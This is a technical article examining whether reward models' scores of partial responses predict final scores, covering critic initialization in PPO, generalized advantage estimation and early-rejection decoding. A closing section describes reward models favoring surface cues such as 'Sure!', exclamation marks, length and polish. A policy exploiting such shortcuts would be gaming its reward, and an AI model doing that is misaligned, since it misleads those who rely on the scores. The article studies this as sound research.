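Suppose a rater rejects a program because they expect it to crash. The reward model learns to give finished programs with that bug a low score, so its final score reflects a crash that would happen after the response ends. Halfway through the program, before the policy has written the faulty line, V depends on how likely the policy is to write it, and the rater's label contains no information about that probability. The rater's expectations therefore change the final scores that V averages over, but they don't teach the reward model to compute the average.

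The two futures overlap when a response stops partway through a task. If a response contains half an essay and an offer to write the rest, its value depends partly on text the policy hasn't written yet. A rater who prefers it is predicting that text, and the reward model trains on the prediction at the end-of-text token. Such responses could teach a reward model something about how unfinished work turns out, but only when the work breaks off at a natural stopping point.

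If people labeled unfinished responses, their labels and their expectations about what comes next would overlap completely. In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue that people judge partial reasoning by imagining how it will continue and comparing it with what the writer could have done instead. They rely on psychological research about how people imagine outcomes and on better results from models trained under this assumption, not on a direct study of raters.

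If they are right, comparing fragments will not determine the reward at each step in the way Skalse and colleagues proved, because that proof requires people to judge a fragment only by the reward earned within it. A reward model trained on such comparisons would instead learn people's forecasts of how the text will continue. Those forecasts would depend on the writer the raters had in mind, who might be much more competent than the policy that actually finishes the text.

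## What does a reward model output before the response is finished?

Before a response ends, an ordinary reward model's output only weakly predicts how the response will turn out. For models with up to 8 billion parameters, comparing the outputs halfway through two responses identifies the better one about 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. For larger models, the figure is about 60%. The outputs also tend to rise as a response nears its end, whatever its quality. This rise matters in reinforcement learning because developers long initialized critics from reward models.

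### Ranking two responses at the halfway point

The most direct measurements come from Nikulkov, who trained seven reward models with the standard Bradley-Terry loss. Six started from Qwen3, a family of open language models from Alibaba, and one from Meta's Llama 3.1. Nikulkov trained them on 90% of Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K, a public dataset of about 80,000 comparisons, and tested them on the other 10%. For each test pair, Nikulkov recorded the models' outputs at the halfway point and the end of both responses, without adding an end-of-text token at the halfway point. Middle-token accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher halfway output.

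| Starting model | Accuracy at the end | Middle-token accuracy | Mean squared jump between neighboring tokens | Mean squared distance from the final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9% | 48.0% | 5.35 | 10.70 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5% | 52.3% | 3.91 | 6.22 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3% | 50.4% | 8.12 | 20.58 |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3% | 52.0% | 4.27 | 10.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 51.1% | 9.18 | 13.62 |
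| Qwen3 14B | 93.2% | 60.1% | 1.79 | 5.16 |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5% | 60.1% | 0.99 | 2.10 |

With about 8,000 test pairs, sampling error should rarely shift accuracy by more than about a point. Accuracy also varies between training runs. In a separate set of experiments, a Llama model trained with the same loss and data reached 53.4% halfway through the response instead of 51.1%. Differences of two or three points from 50% therefore mean little, and the smallest model's halfway outputs slightly favored the worse response.

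The result also holds on other data. Nikulkov trained one reward model on each of three preference datasets and tested each model on all three. Across the nine combinations, accuracy at the end ranged from 58.1% to 92.6%, but middle-token accuracy stayed between 48.9% and 53.8%. Extra training to forecast raised middle-token accuracy to as much as 88.9%, so the first halves of the responses contain useful information that the halfway output doesn't reflect after ordinary training.

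The outputs also jump around too much to be forecasts. A true forecast changes only when the text brings news, and nobody can predict news in advance, so its changes don't systematically cancel out. Its expected squared error at any prefix is therefore the sum of the expected squared changes from there to the end. In the 32B model, the mean squared jump from one token to the next was 0.99. If a forecast made jumps of that size throughout a 200-token response, its squared error at the halfway point would be about

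100 × 0.99 = 99

The model's outputs were much closer to its final scores than that, with a mean squared distance of 2.10. Most of its jumps must have reversed earlier ones. A forecast could match both numbers only if nearly all its changes came in the first few tokens and it then stayed almost flat. The other six models show the same mismatch.

Nikulkov plots how model outputs change over the course of a response to the prompt "Give me the first 10 numbers of the Fibonacci sequence". The response contains a 10 where there should be an 8. The ordinary reward model's output is noisy throughout, while the output of a model trained to forecast drops sharply at the wrong number.

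### What the larger models' 60% could mean

An accuracy of 60.1% is far outside sampling error, so the halfway outputs of the 14B and 32B models contain some information, though not much, about which response people preferred. If the gaps between the two scores follow a bell curve, 60.1% means the average gap in favor of the preferred response is about a quarter of the gaps' standard deviation. At the end of the response, the 32B model's average gap is about 1.5 standard deviations.

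A reward model's accuracy at middle tokens could reflect a weak forecast of how the response will end, an ability that appears as language models get larger and better at predicting text. It could also reflect a grade of the text so far, since a response with a better first half usually ends up better. Accuracy alone can't separate these explanations. A better test would compare prefixes that are equally good but have different prospects, such as two correct half-solutions to math problems, one with only easy steps left and the other with a hard step still to come. A model that grades the text so far should score them about equally, while a model that forecasts should give the one with easy steps left a higher score.

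Better grading of finished responses does not seem to be enough to make a model accurate at the middle token. The Llama model's accuracy was 92.6% at the end, close to the 14B model's 93.2%, but only 51.1% at the middle token.

Differences in training also complicate the comparison. Nikulkov used batches of 32 pairs for the models with up to 8 billion parameters and effective batches of 16 for the two larger ones. Nikulkov trained every model for one pass through the data at the same learning rate, so the two larger models received about twice as many updates. Middle-token accuracy rose by eight points between 8B and 14B, where the batch size changed, and not at all between 14B and 32B, where the model size more than doubled. We would expect this if batch size mattered more than model size, but two data points can't establish it. Training a 14B model with batches of 32 would be an easy check.

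### Why the outputs rise toward the end

Huang and colleagues had noticed a different pattern two years earlier in reward models for Reddit summaries. Before the end-of-text token, the outputs were almost always negative, for every policy and every reward model they looked at. They print the outputs for one summary, which begins "Been with GF for 5" and ends "leave me alone?":

| Token | Output |
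|---|---|
| with | −5.85 |
| GF | −4.99 |
| for | −7.04 |
| 5 | −6.57 |
| … | … |
| leave | −4.63 |
| me | −3.93 |
| alone | −1.83 |
| ? | 0.24 |
| end-of-text token | 0.65 |

The minus signs mean little by themselves because the zero point of the scores is arbitrary. The distance from the final score is more informative. If the policy's summaries usually score around 0.65, the value at the word "for" should also be around 0.65. An output of −7.04 is therefore about 7.7 points too low, and outputs like it would fail the bias test badly.

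In this summary, most of the rise happened before the end-of-text token. The output climbed by 4.87 points from "leave" to the question mark, then by only 0.41 at the end-of-text token. If the network had used that token as a switch, most of the rise would have happened there. The output seems instead to have risen as the sentence became complete, as a stop-here score would, because the summary would be bad if it broke off after "leave" but is nearly finished after "leave me alone?" This is a single example, though, and Huang and colleagues treat the earlier outputs as invalid numbers, not as scores.

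The steady rise can occur even when halfway rankings are no better than chance. Suppose two responses have final scores of 2 and 0, and at the halfway point the reward model outputs −3 plus random noise for each. The halfway outputs differ only by noise, so comparing them doesn't help predict which response will score higher. Yet the output still rises by several points within each response. The shared −3 cancels when comparing two responses at the same stage, like the constant C(x) that the loss leaves undetermined for each prompt.

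It does not cancel when someone compares two stages of the same response, which is exactly what a critic's outputs are for.

### What happens when a critic starts as a reward model

For years, the usual algorithm for RLHF was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a critic alongside the policy. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that the reward model stays fixed to give the policy a stable target, while PPO updates the critic after each batch because the value function it estimates changes as the policy improves.

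The reward model and the critic both turn text into a single number, so developers commonly made the critic by copying the reward model, as Huang and colleagues did. This practice in effect tests whether reward models already forecast how a response will turn out. If they do, their copies should work well as critics from the first training step.

PPO uses the critic to decide which tokens deserve credit. The advantage of a token is how much better the response turned out, or seems to be turning out, than the critic expected before that token. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely. The standard way to compute it is generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which starts from the change in the critic's estimate at each token:

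δ_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

Here s_t is the prefix before token t, and r_t is the reward for that token, which is zero except at the end-of-text token. After the end-of-text token, V is zero. GAE then adds up the changes from token t onward, giving less weight to later ones:

A_t = δ_t + λδ_{t+1} + λ²δ_{t+2} + …

λ lies between 0 and 1. When λ is 1, the intermediate estimates cancel and the advantage is the final reward minus V(s_t). When λ is 0, the advantage depends only on the critic's next estimate. Lower values reduce random variation but make the advantage depend more on the critic's accuracy. A common setting is 0.95.

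Suppose a response has five tokens and everything that the policy could write earns a reward of 1. The true value is then 1 at every prefix, no token makes any difference, and every advantage should be 0. Now let the critic be a copy of a reward model whose outputs rise from −4 to 0. With λ = 0.95, GAE gives:

| Token | Critic's output before it | Change δ | Advantage | Correct advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
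| 1 | −4 | 1 | 4.52 | 0 |
| 2 | −3 | 1 | 3.71 | 0 |
| 3 | −2 | 1 | 2.85 | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | 1 | 1.95 | 0 |
| 5 (end-of-text) | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |

Every token appears to have improved the response, the earliest ones most. The outputs that Huang and colleagues printed have the same effect. If a critic started with those outputs, the word "me" would get an advantage of 4.91 and the end-of-text token only 0.41.

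### Why long reasoning collapsed

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) found this pattern when they trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason at length about competition math. A rule-based checker gave 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so they used a reward model only to initialize the critic. Soon after training began, the responses became much shorter and accuracy fell.

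The checker scored only the final answer, so nothing in its scoring rule favored short responses. Yuan and colleagues therefore examined the advantages and found that they were more positive at earlier tokens, where the critic's outputs were lower. They attribute both patterns to a mismatch in training. A reward model learns to score finished responses, and it tends to give lower outputs for earlier prefixes because they are less complete.

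The GAE formula shows one way in which this could shorten responses. Say the critic outputs −4 at some prefix. If the policy stops there with a right answer, the advantage of stopping is 1 − (−4) = 5. If it instead writes 100 more tokens and reaches the same right answer, while the critic's output climbs by 0.05 per token, the advantage of the first of those tokens is

0.05 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95⁹⁹) = 0.99

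Both routes earn the same reward, but training would reinforce stopping about five times as strongly. Stopping with a wrong answer would also have a positive advantage of −1 − (−4) = 3. An accurate critic would never output less than −1 here, so stopping with a wrong answer could not have a positive advantage.

Yuan and colleagues made two changes. The first, value pretraining, trains the critic before the policy starts to learn. The frozen policy generates responses, and the critic learns to predict their actual final rewards.

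The other change is to the critic's targets during the main training. These also came from GAE with λ = 0.95, so the final reward had almost no influence on the targets for early tokens. A hundred tokens before the end, the reward's weight is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. Yuan and colleagues set λ to 1 for the critic's targets and kept 0.95 for the policy's advantages, which they call decoupled GAE.

They report that the two changes raised accuracy on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard high-school competition, from 5.6% to 49.0%, but that comparison also doubles the length limit from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens. With the limit held at 8,000 tokens, value pretraining alone raised accuracy from plain PPO's 5.6% to 29.4%, and both changes together raised it to 41.9%.

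Their experiments do not include decoupled GAE without value pretraining. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), also at ByteDance, tested that case in a follow-up, *VAPO*. They combined both changes with five others, then removed each of the seven in turn. The full method scored 60% on AIME. Removing decoupled GAE lowered the score to 33%. Removing value pretraining lowered it most, to 11%, with the same collapse as plain PPO, which scored 5%.

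This is strong evidence that a copied reward model is a bad critic for long reasoning. It is weaker evidence that copying a reward model is worse than starting from another untrained critic, because neither set of experiments included one. The link between the critic's outputs and token position suggests that the problem comes from the reward model, but any critic that has not yet learned the policy's success rate will mislead PPO to some extent.

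### Are there useful features under the misleading output?

Two teams training chat models each compared a critic that started from the reward model with one that started from a language model trained to follow instructions but not to score text.

In the earlier comparison, from 2023, the critic's starting point made little difference. It affected how stable the numbers were early in training, but both critics later led to similar results. Training the critic in advance helped more than either starting point.

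In the other comparison, from 2024, the critic initialized from the reward model had a higher loss for the first few rounds of training. After about 20 rounds, its loss was consistently lower and the policy earned higher rewards. The team suggested that the critic started poorly because grading and forecasting are different tasks, but later did better because a reward model already better represents what makes a response good.

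The experiment supports the conclusion that the reward model had useful features, but not that its output was misleading. The 2024 team had discarded the reward model's output layer and given the critic a new one, so the later benefit must have come from the rest of the network, and the old output layer can't have caused the high early loss.

The useful features may not be forecasts either. A network that recognizes factual errors, rudeness and irrelevant detail can more easily learn which prefixes lead to bad responses, even if it has never predicted an ending. To find out whether the network's hidden states already encode a forecast, researchers would need to freeze the network and train only a probe on those states, whereas these experiments kept training the whole critic.

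Nikulkov found that a critic copied from an ordinary reward model took 20 to 30 steps, with 1,024 responses in each, to reach good accuracy. This suggests that the copy had more wrong with it than its zero point, since far fewer responses should have been enough to correct that.

Yuan and colleagues saw two phases in value pretraining. The loss first fell quickly, as the critic's outputs moved into the right range, and then kept falling slowly. They stopped pretraining at different points and measured AIME accuracy after 100 steps of policy training:

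| Steps of value pretraining | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50 | 20.6% |
| 100 | 30.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% |

The gain between 50 and 100 steps suggests that the critic learned something important during the slow phase. Yuan and colleagues describe this as learning which tokens are more advantageous, and they think the drop at 150 steps may be due to overfitting. If the critic had started with a good forecast that was only on the wrong scale, the fast phase should have been enough. However, long mathematical reasoning may be an unusually hard case for a reward model, and a chat critic may start with a better forecast.

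It is harder to say why copied critics ruined the math training but did little visible harm in chat. Length is probably part of the reason, since an early token in a long solution is thousands of tokens away from the reward. Chat training also usually penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point, which limits the damage while the critic improves. Yuan and colleagues set this penalty to zero.

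### How developers train critics in 2026

Many developers now train without a critic. According to *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), the dominant recipe for reasoning models is to sample several responses to the same prompt and compute a baseline from their rewards. Every token in a response then gets the same credit, which avoids errors from an inaccurate critic but doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones.

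Developers who keep the critic usually train it on actual outcomes before PPO begins. *Start Classifying* (2026) lists this value pretraining among the refinements that recent systems often add to PPO. When a program checks the answers, there may be no reward model to initialize the critic from.

*S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how to do this, for models with 1.5 billion to 397 billion parameters. Its critic starts with a new output layer. In a 35-billion-parameter model, this layer has only 2,048 weights, but it accounted for more than 99% of the squared gradient in the first ten updates. Making the layer's initial weights much smaller reduced the early loss from 0.72 to 0.45.

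The choice of responses used to train the critic also mattered. Only 5.0% of the initial policy's responses longer than 24,000 tokens were correct, compared with 61.8% of responses that long late in training. A critic trained only on the initial policy's responses would learn that very long responses almost always fail, and would undervalue them once the policy improved. Shen and colleagues pretrained the critic on responses from several policies of different strengths. This critic predicted rewards better early in training, and the policy learned faster, although the two critics they compared also saw different amounts of data.

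With the full method, the 35-billion-parameter model averaged 80.5 on seven benchmarks, compared with 76.4 for a strong method without a critic. Each training step took 27% to 40% longer.

A pretrained critic still needs to be kept up to date. *VASPO* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) updates the critic on each new batch of responses before computing the advantages, so that its estimates fit the current policy. The critic also reads a worked solution that the policy can't see, but it still has to predict whether the policy will succeed without that solution.

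General skill at judging text does not replace this kind of training. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) uses a critic that writes out its reasoning before giving an estimate. The critic learns first from example reasoning and then from the actual rewards of a frozen policy, because the examples alone did not make its estimates accurate. The paper also reports that GPT-5, a much stronger language model, estimated values poorly without enough information about the policy that would finish the text.

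## Do the scores of cut-off responses predict the final scores?

The scores of cut-off responses predict the final scores to some extent, often well enough to be useful. Methods that generate many responses and drop the low-scoring ones partway through can match searches that use much more compute. But the cut-off text is also part of the finished response, so the two scores would correlate even if the reward model graded only the text so far. The published correlations therefore can't show whether reward models predict how the rest of a response will go.

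### Dropping weak responses early

Best-of-N is the simplest way to use a reward model without training the policy. The policy writes N responses to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Most of the computing time goes into responses that the developer discards. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024) saves some of this time by starting with a very large batch of responses and scoring them all when the graphics processor (GPU) is about to run out of memory. The method then discards a fixed share of the responses, such as the lowest-scoring half, and lets the others continue until memory fills up again.

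One of Sun and colleagues' prompts asks how to steal money from someone's bank account. A refusal scored 2.92 after 256 tokens and 8.19 at the end, while a response that began to explain how hackers work scored −1.88 and −0.50 at the same points. Across 1,000 responses to one prompt, they found a substantial correlation between the scores at 256 tokens and the final scores. Dropping every response that scored lower at 256 tokens than the one that finished with the highest score would have saved about 85.5% of the tokens, though nobody knows that cutoff in advance. They also computed the correlation separately for each of 100 prompts and plotted the results, which they describe as positive, but they do not state an average.

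The refusal's early score was 5.27 points below its final score. That doesn't matter for dropping responses, which only requires the right order. With one pair of models, a single GPU that dropped low-scoring responses early reached rewards for which Best-of-N needed 16 to 32 GPUs, or about 1,920 to 3,840 responses. If the early scores were noise, the surviving responses would be no better than the dropped ones, so the early scores must have contained information about the final ones. Sun and colleagues still expect a reward model trained as a value function to be much more accurate for this purpose.

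*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) builds a response of up to 128 tokens in blocks of 32. For each block, it samples several candidates and keeps the one that gives the text so far the highest score. On 50 prompts from a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, the Pearson correlation between the early and final scores rose from 0.51 after the first block to 0.97 after the third. Kendall's τ, which compares only rankings, rose from 0.42 to 0.84. Without ties, the share of pairs that the early and final scores put in the same order is (1 + τ) / 2, so it rose from 71% to 92%.

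The search worked best when it sampled more candidates for the early blocks. With Llama 3.1 8B as the policy, GPT-4.1 rated the resulting responses above ordinary ones 78% of the time. The figure was 76% with equal sampling, 72% with more candidates for the late blocks, and 69% for the best of 30 whole responses. The early scores were useful here, but harmlessness may be an easy case because the opening often determines whether the response will be a refusal.

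Quamar and colleagues call their scorer a process reward model, but on these prompts they used a general-purpose model trained on human preference data. *Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.78 after 32 tokens for actual process reward models. Those models learn to score individual steps, so the figure isn't evidence about reward models trained only on finished responses.

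### Cutting where a unit of meaning ends

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, claim that an ordinary reward model's score approximates the value function if the cut falls where a unit of meaning ends. They find such places from the policy's uncertainty about the next token, measured by the entropy:

H(t) = −Σ π(v | text so far) · log π(v | text so far), summed over all possible next tokens v

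Here π is the policy's probability for each token. The entropy is zero when the policy gives one token all the probability. With natural logarithms, an entropy of 3 corresponds to an even choice between about 20 tokens. A language model's entropy tends to be low within a phrase and higher at the first token of the next one. Li and colleagues therefore end a segment just before any token whose entropy reaches a threshold, which they set to 3 for a Llama model and 2 for a Mistral model. They also end a segment that gets too long, for example at 32 tokens. The reward model scores the text up to the cut, and the method either accepts the new segment or samples another.

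With the Llama model, the method took 76 minutes to generate 100 responses, and their average final score was 8.30. Best-of-N with 20 responses per prompt took 235 minutes and averaged 7.65. Scores at these cuts correlated more strongly with the final scores than scores at fixed lengths did.

A stronger correlation does not make the score a value function, and another of their findings is evidence that it isn't one. In randomly generated responses, longer prefixes scored higher on average, so the method raises its acceptance threshold as the response gets longer. V has no such trend, because its average change is zero when the policy writes freely.

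The claim is also ambiguous about which forecast the score approximates. Li and colleagues define V as the plain average of the final rewards, but their derivation of the sampling rule needs a soft value:

soft value = β · log E[exp(final reward / β)]

With β set to 0.7, the tree with two equally likely endings worth 3 and −1 has a soft value of about 2.5 and a plain average of 1, so a score could not be close to both.

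The entropy rule may matter less than whether the text could pass for a finished response. When Li and colleagues cut at full stops instead, the Mistral model's average final score rose from 12.17 to 13.44 and GPT-4's rating rose from 7.66 to 7.80, though the policy needed 55% more computing steps. A text that ends in a full stop resembles a short finished response, which is what the reward model learned to grade. The good results could therefore come from the reward model accurately scoring the text as if it ended there.

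### Scores that jump from sentence to sentence

*TreeBoN* (Qiu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tracked a reward model's score sentence by sentence for 100 prompts and called the scores of unfinished responses "chaotic". In one of its two printed examples, a response about statistical variance, the score fell by 6.13 after a sentence that ended "you can use the following formula:". It rose by only 0.56 when the formula appeared, then by 4.12 when the response began to define the symbols.

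A forecast of the final score should hardly change at that colon, since the policy is almost certain to write a formula next. A stop-here score, which rates the response as if it ended there, should fall because that response would be useless. But the stop-here explanation doesn't fit the other example, in which the score rose by 3.05 at the line "Example:", even though stopping there would be just as bad.

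Scores can fluctuate and still correlate with the final score, so Qiu and colleagues checked the correlation. They used a reward model and an entropy threshold from Li and colleagues' experiments and sampled responses of up to 192 tokens to a single prompt. They cut each response at a third of its length, or at the last high-entropy token before that. They found barely any correlation, though it was slightly stronger at the entropy cuts. This conflicts less with Sun and colleagues' result than it seems to, because Qiu and colleagues tested only one prompt and their cuts left at most 64 tokens, a quarter as many as Sun and colleagues had.

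Qiu and colleagues then tested whether the scores could guide a search. Their method starts 128 responses, keeps the best quarter at each of several cuts, and writes four continuations of each survivor. They compared the result with Best-of-N using 128 responses, with GPT-4 as the judge:

| Maximum length in tokens | Guided by an ordinary reward model | Guided by a log-ratio reward |
|---|---|---|
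| 192 | 50.5% | 63.6% |
| 384 | 51.7% | 62.2% |
| 576 | 51.3% | 58.2% |
| 768 | 53.0% | 51.3% |

The percentages show how often the judge preferred the search, with a margin of about 3 points. The log-ratio reward, which compares the probabilities two language models assign to the text, was a much better guide for short responses, but not for the longest ones.

The ordinary reward model's early scores may have been useful even though the search only tied with Best-of-N. If the search dropped responses at random, its 128 final responses would descend from a few shared openings, so they would vary less than 128 independent responses and the best of them would usually be worse. The early scores may have contained just enough information to make up for this.

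### Guidance at every token

A stricter test is to use the reward model in choosing every token. ARGS, an earlier method, takes the most likely next tokens, scores the prefix that each would create, adds a multiple of that score to the token's log-probability, and picks the token with the highest total. These prefixes differ only in their last token, so the reward model has to detect small differences, usually in the middle of a sentence.

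Rashid and colleagues compared ARGS with the same kind of guidance from a reward model that they had trained for an additional epoch on prefixes. For summaries of Reddit posts, a separate reward model trained on full responses gave these average scores:

| Method | Average final score |
|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.11 |
| Ordinary reward model, highest-scoring token | 1.57 |
| Prefix-trained reward model, highest-scoring token | 2.06 |
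| Prefix-trained reward model, sampled token | 2.36 |
| Best of 10 whole responses | 2.20 |

The standard errors are about 0.2, or 0.3 without guidance. GPT-4 chose the summaries from the prefix-trained model with sampling over those from the ordinary reward model 73% of the time. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of varied instructions, the average scores were −0.18 without guidance, 0.01 with the ordinary reward model and 0.21 with the prefix-trained one. In English-to-German translation, BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, was 31.7 without guidance, 29.4 with the ordinary reward model and 33.2 with the prefix-trained one. The margins of error are about 3.5 points, so the differences in BLEU could be chance.

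The ordinary reward model did worse than the prefix-trained one, but on summaries it did much better than no guidance. This is compatible with Theorem 1, which allows arbitrary prefix scores but does not imply that training will produce them. The advantage of training on prefixes depended on the amount of data. When Rashid and colleagues used as many prefixes as there were full responses in the original dataset, the average score was 1.64, hardly better than the ordinary model's 1.57. With one and a half times as many, it was 2.32.

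### Why a correlation can arise without foresight

Suppose the final score is the sum of the qualities of the two halves, which vary equally and independently. If a reward model grades only the first half, its score will have a correlation of 1/√2, or 0.71, with the final score. More generally, if the text so far accounts for a fraction f of the variance in the final score, the correlation is √f, which is 0.50 after a quarter of the text and 0.87 after three quarters.

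Quamar and colleagues found a correlation of 0.51 between scores after the first of four blocks and final scores, which is about what this simple model predicts for a grader with no foresight. After the third block the correlation was 0.97, higher than the 0.87 the model predicts, but scores also varied much less between candidates for the later blocks. By the fourth block the variance had fallen by more than 75%, so that block could change the final score only slightly.

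In this example, the grade of the first half is also the correct forecast, up to a constant, because the first half contains no clues about the second. The grade and the forecast differ only when there are such clues, for instance when the response uses a method that the policy usually gets wrong. If clues predicted half of the variance in the second half's grade, a true forecast would have a correlation of 0.87 with the final score. The grade of the first half would still have a correlation of 0.71, as long as the clues were unrelated to it. Researchers who measure 0.71 therefore can't tell whether the reward model missed clues or there were none.

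In one of Sun and colleagues' experiments, early rejection worked with a score that measured only the text already written. They wanted to find the response most probable under the policy, so instead of a reward model they used the average log-probability of the tokens so far. The method found responses with an average perplexity of 1.55 (lower means more probable), compared with 1.70 for Best-of-N with 3,840 responses, which used far more compute.

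Responses that end before the cut raise the correlation further, because their early and final scores are identical by definition. Sun and colleagues keep these responses in the comparison. If many responses are short, a large part of the correlation may come from texts that were already complete at the cut.

Pooling responses to different prompts can produce a correlation between early and final scores even when the early score does not help choose between responses to the same prompt. For example, the pooled correlation is 0.5 if half of the variance in both scores comes from the prompt and the rest is unrelated noise. This split is realistic, since Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that differences between prompts accounted for similar shares of the variance. Sun and colleagues avoided the problem by computing correlations within each prompt. Neither Li and colleagues nor Quamar and colleagues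 say whether they did the same.

### How can halfway rankings be no better than chance?

These results seem hard to square with Nikulkov's finding that most reward models rank two responses at chance level halfway through. The studies differ in several ways:

| | Reward model | Reads | Position of the cut | Comparison within a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Mistral 7B | left to right | 256 tokens | yes |
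| Li and colleagues | Llama 7B | left to right | high-entropy tokens | not stated |
| Quamar and colleagues | DeBERTa | both directions | every 32 tokens | not stated |
| Qiu and colleagues | Llama 7B | left to right | a third of the length | yes, one prompt |
| Rashid and colleagues (summaries) | DeBERTa | both directions | every token | yes |
| Nikulkov | Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 | left to right | halfway | yes |

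Nikulkov also used a different standard of success. Middle-token accuracy measures agreement with people's preferences, while the correlations measure agreement with the reward model's own final score. This explains only a little of the gap. Suppose an early score agrees with the final score on 71% of pairs, as after Quamar and colleagues' first block, and the final score agrees with people on 92%. If the two kinds of error are independent, the early score should agree with people on

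0.71 × 0.92 + 0.29 × 0.08 = 68%

of pairs, still far above chance. Nor did Nikulkov's responses lack early clues, since extra training made the halfway rankings much more accurate.

The way the text enters the reward model could matter more. Nikulkov read the halfway output without an end-of-text token, while decoding methods cut the text and submit it as a new input. For a model that reads left to right, the two approaches give the same score unless the software adds an end marker to the cut text, as chat-formatting software often does automatically. The decoding method would then use stop-here scores, read at a position that the training loss covers.

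Sun and colleagues' formulas include the end-of-text token for finished responses but not for cut-off ones, though their software may have differed from the formulas. Li and colleagues found that such details can affect results. They normally pass tokens straight from the policy to the reward model, but have to pass plain text when the two models divide text into tokens differently. Passing plain text made ARGS produce worse responses.

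DeBERTa reads in both directions, so the hidden state at every token depends on the whole input, including later tokens. A score read halfway through a complete response would be influenced by the second half. To avoid this, researchers have to submit the cut text as a complete input, normally closed by a separator token, which makes the result resemble a stop-here score. Results with DeBERTa are therefore weak evidence about the mid-response outputs that Nikulkov measured.

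Early rejection can also work when the rankings are quite inaccurate. If scores follow a bell curve, ranking 60% of pairs correctly corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31. Keeping the top half would raise the average final score of the remaining responses by a quarter of a standard deviation, and repeating this several times among thousands of responses would raise it further. Nikulkov's two largest models, which reached 60%, might be accurate enough.

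That doesn't explain why Sun and colleagues succeeded with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, when Nikulkov found accuracy close to 50% at that size. Sun and colleagues may have added an end marker, cut the responses off late, included many responses that had already finished, or used prompts whose openings determine the outcome. Any one of these could explain the result. Scoring the same cut-off responses with and without an end marker, after removing those that had already finished, would narrow down the possibilities.

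### Fixing the prefix and resampling the ending

A more decisive test would compare the prefix score with V itself, which researchers can estimate by sampling:

1. Let a chosen policy write a response, and cut it at some token.
2. Have the same policy write many different continuations of that prefix, such as 64.
3. Score every finished response with the reward model and average the scores. This average estimates V.
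4. Compare it with the prefix score, both with and without an end-of-text token.

The score of a single ending depends partly on chance, so even a perfect forecast can correlate weakly with it. Averaging over many continuations removes most of this chance variation. If V has a variance of 1 across prefixes and the final scores vary around V with a variance of 3, a perfect forecast would have a correlation of only 0.5 with the score of one finished response, but 0.98 with the average over 64 continuations. The weak correlation that Qiu and colleagues found is therefore also ambiguous, because two thirds of each response had not yet been written.

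The prefixes should come from the same prompt and have the same length, so that neither score differences between prompts nor the upward trend in scores can create a correlation. Resampling alone is not enough, because the prefix is part of the finished text and V therefore also depends on the quality of the text so far. Researchers would have to apply the test to matched pairs that are equally good so far but have different prospects, such as the two half-finished math solutions described earlier. People or a separate model should grade the prefixes for matching, because matching on the reward model's own stop-here score would make it impossible to test that score as a forecast.

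Some pairs will appear to have different prospects only because of sampling noise. Researchers could avoid this by using half of the continuations to choose the pairs and the other half to measure the difference.

The test needs only a modest amount of compute. With 100 prompts, four cuts per prompt and 64 continuations per cut, the policy would write 25,600 continuations, fewer than the 26,880 responses that Best-of-N generates for seven prompts when N is 3,840. Li and colleagues do not report this test, although it would directly check their claim that the score approximates V. Mudgal and colleagues' method for training a value function already samples endings from the policy and scores them, so much of the necessary software exists.

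## Are preferences for length and style a form of prediction?

Preferences for length and style are mostly not a form of prediction, because reward models show them when scoring finished responses, where there is no text left to predict. These preferences are easy to mistake for prediction because the length and style of an unfinished response can be real clues about how it will end. They also complicate measurements of prediction, since a reward model that favors longer text can give a response higher scores as it gets longer, and can rank two half-finished responses correctly, without predicting anything.

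### How to tell a forecast from a shortcut

Suppose a user asks for something that chatbots sometimes refuse, and a response opens with "Sure!" The policy will probably go on to help, so this opening should raise V. Similarly, "Here are ten reasons" makes a long list likely, and a polished first sentence suggests that a capable model is writing.

If a reward model uses a cue such as "Sure!" to forecast that help will follow, the cue's influence on the score fades once the model has read the text that follows. The complete response shows whether it contains the help, so "Sure!" adds no further information. If the cue still influences the final score, the model is using it as a shortcut.

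Suppose responses that open with "Sure!" turn out to be worth 2 on average and other responses 0. A good forecast after the first word is then 2 if that word is "Sure!" and 0 otherwise. Now take two finished responses that give the same help, worth 1, only one of which opens with "Sure!" If both score 1, the opening no longer affects the score. If the one with "Sure!" scores 1.5, the reward model has a shortcut that adds 0.5 points. Real reward models seem to have this shortcut. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists exclamation marks, "as in 'Sure!'", among the features that reward models can favor, along with length and bold text.

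The test works only if responses with and without "Sure!" are otherwise equally good. Responses with "Sure!" are helpful more often, so they would get higher final scores on average even if the reward model used no shortcut.

A cue can also stand in for something the reward model can't check. If the model can't follow a proof, it may rely on how polished the proof looks, because polished proofs won more comparisons in training. Polish is a reasonable basis for estimating quality, but the estimate concerns text that is already there, so it isn't a prediction of the ending.

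A reward model that uses a shortcut could still be forecasting the final score. If that score includes 0.5 points for opening with "Sure!", a perfect forecast includes those points from the first word onward.

### Length as a shortcut

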